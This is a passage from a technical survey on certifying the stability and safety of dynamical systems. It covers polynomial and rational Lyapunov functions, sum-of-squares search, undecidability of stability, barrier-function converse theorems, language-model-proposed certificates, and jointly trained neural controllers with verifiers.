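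A polynomial cannot compensate strongly enough. Let P be a positive homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N, let p(θ) be its values on the unit circle, and let g = p′/(2Np) be its relative slope there. A short calculation shows that P never rises along trajectories exactly when

w(θ) = 1 − 5cos 2θ − g(θ)

is never negative. Now compare second Fourier coefficients. These are the averages of a function times e^(−2iθ), and they measure how strongly it oscillates twice per turn. The function w is nonnegative and has average 1, so its coefficient has size at most 1. For g, Liu and Fitzsimmons factor p into its complex roots and find that the coefficient has size below 1, whatever the degree. Yet w and g add up to 1 − 5cos 2θ, whose coefficient is −5/2. Two numbers of size at most 1 cannot add up to that, so no polynomial works. An argument about lowest-degree terms then excludes analytic functions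 near the origin as well.

The failure persists across an open region of coefficients in a two-parameter family, so unlike the irrational example, this one does not depend on exact coefficient values. There is no simpler homogeneous example, because x² always works in one variable, stable linear systems have quadratic Lyapunov functions, and systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable. Liu and Fitzsimmons also formalised the main result in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program.

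### Ratios of polynomials

The same system does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials:

R = (x² + y²)·[(x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²)]⁵.

Ratios turn out to suffice for the whole class. In their work on homogeneous systems, Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that such a system is asymptotically stable if and only if it has a Lyapunov function of the form

V(x) = p(x)/(x₁² + … + xₙ²)ʳ,

where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. The proof begins with a homogeneous Lyapunov function from a converse theorem. On the unit sphere, that function and its rate of decrease both stay away from zero by some margin. A polynomial can approximate the function and its gradient to within the margin, and dividing by a power of |x| then restores the right scaling.

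The theorem generalises the quadratic certificates of linear systems, for which r = 0 always works, but its certificates have no fixed size. Even for cubic systems in two variables, Ahmadi and El Khadir constructed a family in which the degree of p must grow without limit, so that degree cannot be bounded in terms of the dimension and degree of the system alone. In another family, of degree five, ratios of low degree always suffice, but polynomial Lyapunov functions need arbitrarily high degree.

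### Searching with sums of squares

To use a polynomial template, a program must find coefficients that make both V and −dV/dt positive away from the target. Even checking fixed coefficients is hard, because deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard. The sum-of-squares method instead requires both polynomials to be sums of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition than positivity but easier to test.

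A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm for some vector m of monomials and some symmetric matrix Q without negative eigenvalues. The bracket in the first example of this section expands to 2x² − 2x²y + 2y² + 2x²y². With m = (x, y, xy), the matching matrix Q has rows (2, 0, −1), (0, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 2). Its eigenvalues are 1, 2 and 3, which proves again that the bracket is never negative.

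V and dV/dt are both linear in the unknown coefficients of V. Matching V and −dV/dt, monomial by monomial, with the entries of two matrices, one for each polynomial, therefore gives linear equations. Solving these equations while requiring that the matrices have no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite programme, for which efficient algorithms exist. For a linear system and a quadratic V, the equations are the Lyapunov equation with both P and Q left free.

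The matrices grow quickly. For a homogeneous cubic system with n variables and a V of degree 2d, Ahmadi and Parrilo say the size of the programme is on the order of the binomial coefficient (n + d choose d + 1), the number of monomials of degree d + 1. With 100 variables and a V of degree four, the matrix for −dV/dt has 171,700 rows. For a linear system with 100 variables and a quadratic V, it has 100 rows.

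If the search succeeds and the solution survives a check for rounding errors, the system is stable. A failed search is much less conclusive. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a planar system of degree seven for which software finds no Lyapunov function at degrees 2, 4 and 6 but finds one at degree 8. Here the failures mean that no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 6 or lower exists, because a homogeneous polynomial in two variables is nonnegative exactly when it is a sum of squares. Hilbert showed in 1888 that the two properties differ for most other combinations of degree and number of variables. The difference matters for another system that Ahmadi and Parrilo construct, which has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but none of that degree that passes the sum-of-squares test.

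Raising the degree does not reliably help either. Some homogeneous cubic systems have a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 4 but none of degree 6. The polynomial search would fail at every degree for the system of Liu and Fitzsimmons, although that system is stable.

For homogeneous systems, one can search over ratios of polynomials. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that a stable homogeneous system always has a rational Lyapunov function that passes the sum-of-squares test, so with exact arithmetic, a search that keeps raising the degrees of the numerator and denominator must eventually find one. If the system is unstable, the search runs forever, and the method provides no rule for when to stop.

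### How hard it is to decide stability

Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, even homogeneous ones. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard when all the coefficients are small numbers. They start from a logic puzzle: given a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, is there an assignment of true and false that makes exactly one entry in each clause true? They translate the puzzle into a polynomial that adds

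- xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² for each variable, which is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1;
- (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)² for a clause with entries x₁, x₂ and x₃, with 1 − xᵢ in place of xᵢ where the clause negates it.

The sum is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. Adding one variable turns the sum into a homogeneous polynomial V of degree four, and the system dx/dt = −∇V moves in the direction in which V decreases fastest. The system is asymptotically stable if and only if V is positive away from the origin, which holds if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

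Whenever such a system is stable, the simple function |x|² is a Lyapunov function, because it changes at the rate −8V, so the template causes none of the difficulty. The difficulty is that a complete certificate must also include evidence that V is positive, which amounts to a proof that the puzzle has no solution. If all these stable systems had proofs of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So under the usual assumption that NP ≠ coNP, some stable cubic systems have no compact certificate of any kind.

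Results from 2026 go further and need no such assumption. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide the stability of an equilibrium of a polynomial system with rational coefficients, and he later conjectured that none exists once the dimension and degree are high enough. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved this for plain stability, which does not require convergence, in systems with as few as five variables. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved it for global asymptotic stability, which does require convergence. Their result covers homogeneous systems of every odd degree from three upwards, once the number of variables is large enough. They obtained the original results and a Lean proof with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July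 2026.

Their proof gives a procedure that translates any computer program into a homogeneous system that is stable exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore decide which programs halt, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this.

This settles a question that Ahmadi and El Khadir left open, whether one can compute from the coefficients of a stable homogeneous system a bound on the degree of its rational Lyapunov function. No such bound can be computed. For each fixed degree, an algorithm of Tarski decides whether a rational Lyapunov function of that degree exists. With a computable bound, one could run this algorithm for every degree up to the bound and so decide stability, which is undecidable.

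The same argument applies to any kind of certificate with a checking program that always finishes. If the certificate's length had a computable bound, one could again decide stability by trying every text up to that length. In any such proof language, some stable homogeneous systems therefore have only enormously long certificates. Every stable homogeneous system has a certificate of a known form, and an exhaustive search will eventually find it, but no formula can bound the length of the certificate or the search in advance.

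Polynomial systems that are not homogeneous lack even the first of these assurances. Shevchenko and colleagues leave open whether a program could list all the stable ones, which is equivalent to whether they all have checkable certificates. However, these are worst cases with a very large number of variables, and nobody has computed that number. For homogeneous systems in two variables, such as the cubic one above, Korda reports that stability is decidable.

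### Formulas proposed by language models

The counterexamples to polynomial templates still have Lyapunov functions that fit on one line. One is a logarithm plus a square, one is a degree-four polynomial divided by a degree-two polynomial, and one is r² times an exponential. A search over formulas, rather than over the coefficients of one fixed formula, could in principle find all three.

In 2024 Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to write Lyapunov functions as formulas. To make each training example, they chose a function first and then constructed a system for which it decreases. General-purpose language models have since reduced the need for special training. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a Lyapunov or barrier function, then tries to prove each condition on it exactly.

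A quick test at sampled states first discards candidates with obvious violations. The remaining conditions go to either an SMT solver or Lean. The SMT solver looks for a state that violates the condition and sometimes proves that none exists. Lean checks a proof that a language model writes and revises in response to error messages. Violating states and failed proofs go back to the first model, which may propose up to five candidates. The whole process is limited to 40 minutes per system.

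In one example, the state has two variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin, and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the unit disc as the region that the system never leaves. SMT solvers proved three of the proposal's four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine and had to hold on an unbounded domain, and the only applicable solver timed out after 30 seconds. Two Lean proofs failed on technical errors, but a third showed that at the edge of the disc the barrier function changes at a rate of at least 0.3 in the safe direction.

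For the evaluation Cao and colleagues compiled a benchmark of 105 tasks on stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. They began with 233 entries from earlier publications, and after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates only 80 remained. Just 7 of these had five or more state variables, so they added 11 extended versions of existing systems and 14 new systems. The full method solved 81 tasks, or 77%:

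| Configuration | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal only | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full method | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts the full method's successes that needed no feedback, not the results of a separate experiment, which is why it can exceed the two rows below it.

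The two checkers complement each other. SMT solvers alone could verify every certificate for the 41 solved systems with polynomial equations. For the other 40, SMT solvers verified 18, Lean verified 34, and the two together verified all 40. Of 26 Lean proofs that failed at first, the model repaired 21 when given organised feedback, but just one when told only that the proof had failed.

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with five earlier ones, most of which train a neural network as the certificate. Together, the earlier methods could handle 51 of the systems and appeared to succeed on 19, but only 11 of those successes remained when the conditions had to hold exactly, without numerical tolerances or a small excluded region around the target. The new method solved 40 of the 51. One of the five earlier methods verifies its candidates with sums of squares, and only 3 of its 7 certificates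 passed the stricter check.

The method left 24 of the 105 tasks unsolved, including two that an earlier method had solved, so failure to solve a task is not evidence that the system is unstable or unsafe. The success rate fell to 57% on the new systems, which have more variables. Because stability is undecidable in general, no method can always finish with the right answer, even with better models.

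A learned policy is also harder to certify because the network has already been trained, so it can't be chosen to make the proof easy, and its formula may have thousands of terms. In the control tasks, the model writes the policy together with the certificate and can choose a policy that makes the proof easy. In the disc example, it chose forces of the form −x/(1 + x²), which push towards the origin and always stay within the motor's limits.

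## A safe smooth system with no continuous barrier function

In the last section, polynomial templates failed even though a simple Lyapunov function existed. For safety, the problem can be worse, because some safe systems have no continuous barrier function of the usual kind. The converse Lyapunov theorems do not help here, because a safe system need not converge to anything. It may circle forever or rest at an unstable equilibrium.

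### Circles that trajectories leave outwards

Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give an example in the plane. With r for the distance from the origin, it is

dx/dt = −y + r·x·sin²(1/r),  dy/dt = x + r·y·sin²(1/r),

and the origin is an equilibrium. The only starting state is the origin, and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because a trajectory that starts at the equilibrium stays there. In polar coordinates the equations are

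dr/dt = r²·sin²(1/r),  dθ/dt = 1.

The state turns at constant speed and never moves inwards. Its distance from the origin stays constant where sin(1/r) = 0, which happens on the circles of radius 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, or about 0.318, 0.159 and 0.106. Between two neighbouring circles, trajectories spiral away from the inner one and towards the outer one. (Strictly, the derivatives of this system are not continuous at the origin. Replacing the factor r in front of x and y with exp(−1/r²) makes the system infinitely differentiable and keeps the same circles.)

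A barrier function h must satisfy h ≤ 0 at the origin and h > 0 everywhere else. The definition used so far also requires h to fall wherever it is positive. No function can do that on a circle, because after one full turn h is back at its old value. Maghenem and Sanfelice therefore ask only that h never rise along a trajectory, and show that a continuous h cannot manage even this:

1. On each circle h is constant, since it cannot rise and must return to its old value after a full turn.
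2. A trajectory that starts just outside one circle approaches the next one out. Since h is continuous and never rises on the way, its value on the outer circle is at most its value on the inner one.
3. Repeating this step shows that the value on the largest circle is at most the value on any smaller circle.
4. The circles shrink to the origin, so these values tend to h(0), which is at most zero. The value on the largest circle is then at most zero too, although that circle is unsafe.

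The example works because trajectories that start on each circle stay on it, while those that start just outside move away. Because h is continuous, it must take nearly the same values on the circle and just outside it. A discontinuous function doesn't have this constraint. For example, the function that is 0 at the origin and 1 elsewhere never increases along a trajectory. Any safe system has a certificate of this kind, equal to 0 on the reachable states and 1 on all others.

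A continuous barrier function can also fail to exist when the starting states don't touch the unsafe set. Suppose the starting states fill the disc r ≤ 1/π and the unsafe states are those with r ≥ 1. No trajectory leaves the disc, but one that starts 0.001 outside it reaches r = 1 after about 100 time units. On the circle r = 1, h is at least some positive number m. If h never rises along a trajectory, it is also at least m just outside the disc, and by continuity it is at least m on the disc's edge. But h must be at most zero there, because the edge consists of starting states.

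The result does depend on forbidding h to rise. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, let h rise at a rate that depends on its current value, as long as a quantity that grows at this rate can never leave zero. In the original example h = r² qualifies, since

dh/dt = 2r³·sin²(1/r) ≤ 2h^(3/2),

and a quantity w with dw/dt = 2w^(3/2) that starts at zero stays there. So the system has a smooth certificate after all, under a weaker inequality. This certificate gives no protection against disturbances, because any push away from the origin lets h grow.

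### A converse theorem that excludes cycles

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved that safe systems do have continuously differentiable barrier functions that never increase along the dynamics. They assumed that the dynamics are continuously differentiable and that the region under study, the starting set and the unsafe set are closed and bounded. They also assumed that some continuously differentiable function strictly decreases along the dynamics at every point of the region.

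The last assumption rules out the counterexample, because no function can strictly decrease along a trajectory that stays at an equilibrium or goes all the way round a cycle. The assumption holds if every trajectory that starts in the region eventually leaves a neighbourhood of it. Prajna and Rantzer also suggest removing an equilibrium from the region, but that doesn't work here because the equilibrium is the starting state.

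The proof shows why cycles cause problems. In a finite system, we can try to assign each state a number so that no step raises the number and the unsafe state has a higher number than the starting state. By linear programming duality, if no such assignment exists, there is a flow along the steps from the starting state to the unsafe one, and hence an unsafe path. This argument needs no extra assumption in the finite case. In a continuous system, duality can instead produce a flow that circulates on a cycle and never reaches the unsafe set. A function that strictly decreases along trajectories rules out such flows.

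### Barrier functions that depend on time

Maghenem and Sanfelice's own remedy is a barrier function h(t, x) that depends on time. They follow the trajectory through x backwards for t time units and set h(t, x) to its smallest distance from the starting set. As the system runs, this backward trajectory gets longer but keeps all its earlier points, so h cannot rise. It is zero on the starting states and, if the system is safe, positive on the unsafe states, because no trajectory reaches them from the starting set. They prove that if the starting set is closed and solutions exist for all time, a system is safe exactly when it has a time-dependent barrier function. If the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, h can also be locally Lipschitz.

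In the counterexample, cot(1/r) increases at rate 1 between two circles, which gives an explicit formula. For 1/r between kπ and (k + 1)π,

h(t, x) = 1/(kπ + arccot(cot(1/r) − t)),

where arccot takes values between 0 and π. This is the radius that the state had t time units earlier. At r = 0.212 it falls from 0.212 at t = 0 to 0.162 at t = 10, and it approaches 0.159, the radius of the next circle inwards.

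The formula amounts to solving the equations of motion backwards, which is rarely possible for a nonlinear system. The remedy also adds an unbounded variable, because a checker must confirm the conditions for every t ≥ 0.

A finite horizon removes the unbounded variable. In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider locally Lipschitz systems with bounded disturbances, a closed and bounded starting set, and an open and bounded safe set. They prove that such a system is safe up to time T exactly when it has a continuously differentiable barrier function of state and time. For any T, this result applies to the version of the counterexample that starts in the disc.

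Their proof begins with a function that is negative inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Let V(x, t) be the highest value that this function reaches between t and T under the worst disturbance. If the system is safe, V is negative on the starting states at t = 0, and because the starting set is closed and bounded, V is at most −δ there for some δ > 0. V may have kinks, so Li and colleagues replace it with a smooth function w that differs from it by at most ε and rises at a rate of at most ε. The barrier function is then

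w(x, t) − 2εt + 2(T + 1)ε.

The second term makes it fall at a rate of at least ε, and the third keeps it high enough at the edge of the safe set. These corrections use up part of the margin δ, but at least half remains if ε < δ/(2(2T + 3)). With δ = 0.1, ε must be below about 0.002 for T = 10 and below about 0.000025 for T = 1,000. A longer horizon therefore requires a more accurate function, and the argument does not cover times after T.

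### Robust safety

A third remedy is to require robust safety, which means that for some ε > 0, the system stays safe under every disturbance that changes its velocity by at most ε at each moment. The counterexample is not robustly safe, even when it starts in the disc, because a constant outward push of any size carries the state across all the circles.

Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proved that a robustly safe system with smooth dynamics has a smooth barrier function if the safe region is bounded and the closures of the starting and unsafe sets are disjoint. The disc version of the counterexample, with smooth dynamics, meets all of these conditions except robustness. The proof starts from the set of states that the system can reach under disturbances. An undisturbed trajectory can meet the edge of this set only once. If it met the edge twice,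 small disturbances could push the system out of the set, which is impossible because the set contains every reachable state. Ratschan then defines h near the edge as the time until the trajectory enters the set or, if it has already entered, minus the time since it entered, so h falls at rate exactly 1 along the trajectory. He uses robustness again to show that h is continuous, and then smooths it.

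Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, proved that the closure of the disturbed reachable set is asymptotically stable, so nearby states converge to it. Robust safety therefore guarantees a convergence that plain safety does not, and the converse Lyapunov theorems then give a barrier function. This function remains valid under any disturbance smaller than the original margin. The theorem needs only locally Lipschitz dynamics, so it covers loops with ReLU policies, and Liu also proves a discrete-time version. The disturbed reachable set must stay clear of the closure of the unsafe set, and either this reachable set must be bounded or the dynamics must be globally Lipschitz.

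Maghenem and Ghanbarpour prove the most general version in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (2022; journal version 2025). Their theorem allows an unbounded safe region, a margin that varies from state to state, and a set F(x) of possible velocities at each state x, but F(x) must vary continuously with x. This excludes the averaged model of a policy that jumps between actions, because F(x) grows from a single velocity to a range of velocities at the jump. A barrier function can still prove such a policy safe, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

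Some systems have barrier functions even though they are not robustly safe. The state of an ideal oscillator, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, moves in circles. If it starts with r ≤ ½ and the states with r ≥ 1 are unsafe, then r² − ½ is a barrier function, and it never increases as the state moves. But a small constant outward push would eventually carry the state to r = 1.

### One obstacle and a kink

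Barrier functions often have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and those from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually do. This method computes, for each state, the smallest future distance to the unsafe set, either under a given policy or under the best possible control. A kink can appear where the moment of closest approach switches. For example, if a vehicle passes an obstacle twice, the computed distance is the smaller of the two passing distances, and its slope changes where they are equal. A kink can also appear where the best escape switches from one side of an obstacle to the other.

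Wang and colleagues note that if the distance function is bounded and Lipschitz, the margin over a finite horizon is also Lipschitz, so it may have kinks but no jumps. Over an infinite horizon, the margin can jump. In the disc version of the counterexample, for example, the smallest future distance to the unsafe set is 0.68 on the edge of the disc and zero just outside it. Discounting the future can make the margin continuous again.

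Consider a robot that moves to the right at speed 1 and can add a sideways speed u between −1 and 1:

dx/dt = 1,  dy/dt = u.

The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The best escape is to steer at full speed away from the x-axis, which takes the robot along a diagonal line. For a robot well in front of the obstacle, with |y| ≤ −x, this line passes the origin at distance (|y| − x)/√2. Subtracting this from the radius gives the candidate barrier function

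h = 1 − (|y| − x)/√2.

It has a kink along the x-axis, where escaping upwards and escaping downwards are equally good.

Suppose the policy sets u = 1 for y ≥ 0 and u = −1 for y < 0. On either side of the axis, h stays constant, so a checker that tests h only where it has a derivative will accept it. Random test points will almost never hit the kink, which lies on a single line. But if sensor noise keeps flipping the sign of y near the axis, the two commands average out and the robot drives straight ahead. From (−3, 0), h then rises from −1.12 at a rate of about 0.71 and passes zero at x = −1.41, and the robot hits the obstacle at x = −1.

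A sound checker must therefore test every slope that meets at the kink. Maghenem and Sanfelice use Clarke's generalised gradient, which consists of the limits of nearby gradients and all their weighted averages. On the axis these are the vectors (1/√2, c) with |c| ≤ 1/√2, and the averaged velocities are (1, u) with |u| ≤ 1. The rate of change to test is 1/√2 + cu, which can reach √2. The check requires this rate to be at most zero just outside the region h ≤ 0, so it correctly fails there. In other cases the test can be too strict and reject a valid function. For locally Lipschitz dynamics, Maghenem and Sanfelice also give an exact condition that works for any continuous h.

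A ReLU policy has no jumps, but it cannot pass the obstacle on both sides either. The height at which the robot crosses the line x = 0 depends continuously on its starting height. If some starts on a vertical line lead above the obstacle and others below it, one in between leads straight into it. A policy that always steers upwards avoids this problem and has a smooth barrier function,

h = 1 − (y − x)/√2,

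which is constant along every trajectory. The price is a smaller set of safe starts. From (−1.5, −0.5), for instance, the robot could have escaped downwards, but this policy steers it into the obstacle.

A checker that tests a smooth function h only on the boundary h = 0 can approve an unsafe system. Konda and colleagues discuss the system dx/dt = −1 with the states x ≥ 0 as the safe set. With the sign used here, their function is h = −x³, which changes at the rate 3x². This rate is zero at the boundary, so h passes the test, but a state starting there leaves the safe set at once. The checker must also confirm that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. The barrier functions from the robust theorems of Ratschan and of Maghenem and Ghanbarpour always meet this requirement, because their rate of change on the boundary is strictly negative.

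### Is robustness a fair requirement?

Requiring robust safety is usually reasonable for a physical system, because every model of a vehicle or a reactor is slightly wrong, and a loop that becomes unsafe under arbitrarily small errors is not safe in practice. But the definition requires only some positive margin, which may be far smaller than the model's actual errors. An engineer needs a margin that exceeds the model's known errors.

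When a computer controls a physical system, rounding and delay act as further disturbances. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour apply their theorem to a controller that recomputes its action only at certain moments and holds it constant in between, as a neural network on a chip would. The system can stay safe with updates spaced at least some fixed time apart if three conditions hold: the continuous loop is robustly safe, the safe region is bounded, and the state cannot grow without bound between updates.

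Requiring robustness makes much less sense inside the computer, where flipping one bit of memory can put a correct program into an arbitrary state. If such a flip counted as a small disturbance, few programs would be robustly safe. Digital systems also do not need robustness for a certificate to exist, since a safe finite system always has an inductive invariant.

Robustness also helps with the choice of template. On a bounded region, Ratschan's barrier function satisfies its conditions by a positive margin, so a polynomial that approximates the function and its gradient closely enough is also a barrier function. But the theorem gives no upper bound on the degree the polynomial needs.

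His second theorem comes closer to a bound on size. It shows that, for large enough finite t, the disturbed reachable set up to time t is a certificate after a short extension. If the set is not yet a certificate, running the system for another time step Δ reaches a new point at least distance d from all the points found before. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such points, so this can happen only finitely many times. Liu's version of the key lemma allows any d below (ε/2)/(L + 2/Δ), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. With ε = 0.1 and L = Δ = 1, d is about 1/60. A ten-dimensional box of side 1 then has room for roughly 60¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁷, such points.

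This number is only an upper bound on the steps needed. The set may stop growing much sooner or have a short description. But the bound is exponential in the number of state variables, and none of these theorems gives a polynomial bound. Liu also leaves open whether an algorithm can always compute a certificate for a robustly safe system.

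## Neural controllers trained together with their Lyapunov functions

The converse theorems give no practical way to write down a certificate. Engineers who have not yet fixed the policy can avoid part of this problem by training the policy and its Lyapunov function together, as two neural networks, until a verifier accepts the pair.

### One round of the loop

The usual method is counterexample-guided training. A learner proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function, and a search looks for states where the Lyapunov conditions fail. The learner adds those states to its training data and adjusts both networks, and the search runs again. Once the search finds no more violations, a verifier still has to prove that none exist anywhere in the region.

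The cart with the limited motor shows how a round works. The state p = 0, v = 2 is a counterexample for its function V = (5/4)p² + (1/2)pv + (1/4)v², because V rises there at rate 1. Raising the coefficient of v² from 1/4 to 3/4 changes that rate to −1, and V still falls wherever the motor stays within its limits. But the next search may find p = 10, v = 1, where the new V rises at rate 19. No quadratic works everywhere for this loop, so on an endless track every quadratic candidate has a counterexample. A neural network can represent more functions than a quadratic can, and joint training can also change the policy.

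Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, work with systems that move in discrete steps, from x to x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). They build two of the requirements into the networks. The policy is N(x) − N(x*) + u*, clipped to the motor's limits, where N is a network and u* is the action that holds the system at its target x*. The target is therefore always an equilibrium. The Lyapunov function is

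V(x) = |M(x) − M(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where M is a second network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Whatever the weights, V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

It remains to show that V falls. Yang and colleagues choose a box B around the target and a level ρ, and they verify that every state x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ,  or  V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B,

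for a fixed κ > 0. Let S be the part of B where V < ρ. From any state in S, the next state is in B and has a lower V, so it is in S too. V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at each step, so the trajectory converges, and S lies inside the region of attraction.

Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box B and then certified the largest set V < c that fits inside it. For x⁺ = 0.9x in two variables, with V = |x|² and B = [−1, 1]², this gives a disc of area 3.14. The newer condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

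For training, let F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x), and let H(x⁺) measure how far the next state lies outside the box. The violation at x is

L(x) = max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

with a positive weight c₀. It is zero exactly where the verified condition holds. The loss adds up L over all stored counterexamples. A second term, the sum of max(0, V(x)/ρ − 1) over selected states, pulls those states into S, since otherwise the learner could succeed with a uselessly small region. A third term penalises large weights, which makes the networks flatter and easier to verify.

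Yang and colleagues find counterexamples by starting from random states and following the gradient of L uphill. This takes much less compute than calling a verifier in every round. They run a neural network verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. It uses branch and bound on the box of states.

### The ball around the target

Many of these proofs leave out a small ball around the target, where the decrease in V becomes smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds. For the linear cart loop, V falls at a rate of only one millionth at a distance of 0.001 from the target.

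If nothing else covers the ball, the certificate proves only that trajectories reach it, not that they converge. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) closes this gap by using an SMT solver outside the ball and a linear approximation of the system inside it. Cao and colleagues report complete region-of-attraction proofs for several systems whose original proofs had left out a ball.

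### From two state variables to eight

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced the loop for neural controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They used an SMT solver both to find counterexamples and to give the final proof. According to Yang and colleagues, the method worked poorly on systems with more than two state variables. By 2023 Wu and colleagues had succeeded with four, on a cart that balances a pole. They also reported a controller for a six-variable aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found that the verification code had skipped part of the box. When they corrected the code, the training no longer worked.

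Yang and colleagues verified a controller for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, which took 1.1 hours. In a harder version, the drone has only six distance readings from a lidar sensor, and a third network estimates its state. That proof must cover eight variables, four for the motion and four for the estimation errors, and it took 8.9 hours. When they required V to fall throughout the box, as earlier methods did, the search kept finding counterexamples in both versions.

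Training on individual states removes the violations the search can find, but it doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on boxes of states. The loss for each box contains the verifier's upper bound on the violation, which gradient descent can reduce. Training splits boxes whose bound is still too high in two, along the side that lowers the loss most. For the lidar drone, training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with about 20 million, 94% of which needed no further splitting. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

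With this method, verifying the six-variable drone took 49 seconds and covered a region 16 times as large as before. Verifying the lidar drone took 0.8 hours and covered a region 164 times as large as before. Training took 1.5 hours for the first drone and 2 hours for the second.

The certified regions still fill only part of the boxes, about 88% for a pendulum with a strong motor, 8% for the cart-pole, 1% for the six-variable drone and 0.1% for the lidar drone. Part of this decline is geometric, because a ball that touches every side fills 79% of a square but only 1.6% of an eight-dimensional cube.

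The number of cases grows much faster. The verifier visited 12 sub-boxes for the pendulum and 2.7 billion for the lidar drone. The Lyapunov function is short for both systems, but the proof that it satisfies its conditions for the lidar drone, written out as a tree of cases, would have on the order of a billion leaves.

Controllers trained this way have also become test problems for verifiers. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the six-variable drone but replaces its equations with a small ReLU network. A proof about that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

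### Two stages and Zubov sampling

The learner needs training states from both inside and outside the region. Training only on states outside it tends to make the region collapse towards the target, while training only on states inside it gives no signal to enlarge the region. Random sampling rarely provides the right mixture in higher dimensions, because almost all samples fall outside.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, address this for continuous-time systems with the function

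W(x) = tanh(a∫₀^∞ |φ(t, x)|ᵖ dt),

where φ(t, x) is again the trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. As in the work of Kang and colleagues, W is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. It also satisfies Zubov's equation,

dW/dt = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)|x|ᵖ.

In the first stage, V is a network with outputs between 0 and 1 that learns to imitate W. Gradient steps move one batch of samples into the set V ≤ c, with c close to 1, and another batch to states where V is nearly 1. One part of the loss measures how far V is from satisfying Zubov's equation. Another compares V(x) with a value from a short simulation of length T:

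tanh(a∫₀ᵀ |φ(t, x)|ᵖ dt + artanh V(φ(T, x))).

The network's own estimate at the end of the simulation replaces the rest of the integral, so simulating a few hundredths of a second is enough. A separate term trains the policy to decrease V. Meanwhile, the training box expands to include every state that converging trajectories visit. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the angle range grew from ±1 to ±27.6 and the speed range from ±2 to ±69.6.

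The second stage is counterexample-guided training with the loss max(0, dV/dt), plus terms that keep V from changing too much. The verifier then has to prove that V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box. If both hold, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This inner set corresponds to the excluded ball, and in the formally verified systems it takes up less than 0.1% of the region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it narrows the band between c₁ and c₂ and continues, because the boxes it has proved remain valid.

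Li and colleagues ran the method five times on each system, and every run on the two-variable systems and the cart-pole produced a verified controller. The two-variable proofs took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, a common SMT solver for such problems, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. For the cart-pole, the certified region had a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for the method of Shi and colleagues. Part of that difference arises because Shi and colleagues trained in a fixed box with a volume of 16, which their certified region could not exceed.

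The cart-pole proof took 21 hours, and the method did not produce full proofs for larger systems. For three six-variable systems, Li and colleagues could only report that a strong gradient search found no counterexamples. For the six-variable drone, they also verified a band of width 0.00001 at V = 0.2, which took 58 hours. This proves that trajectories never leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that they converge. For a twelve-variable drone that flies in three dimensions, the gradient search often still found violations after long training, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. Training took up to 51 minutes for two variables, about two hours for the cart-pole and about five hours for six variables.

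### The cost of each added variable

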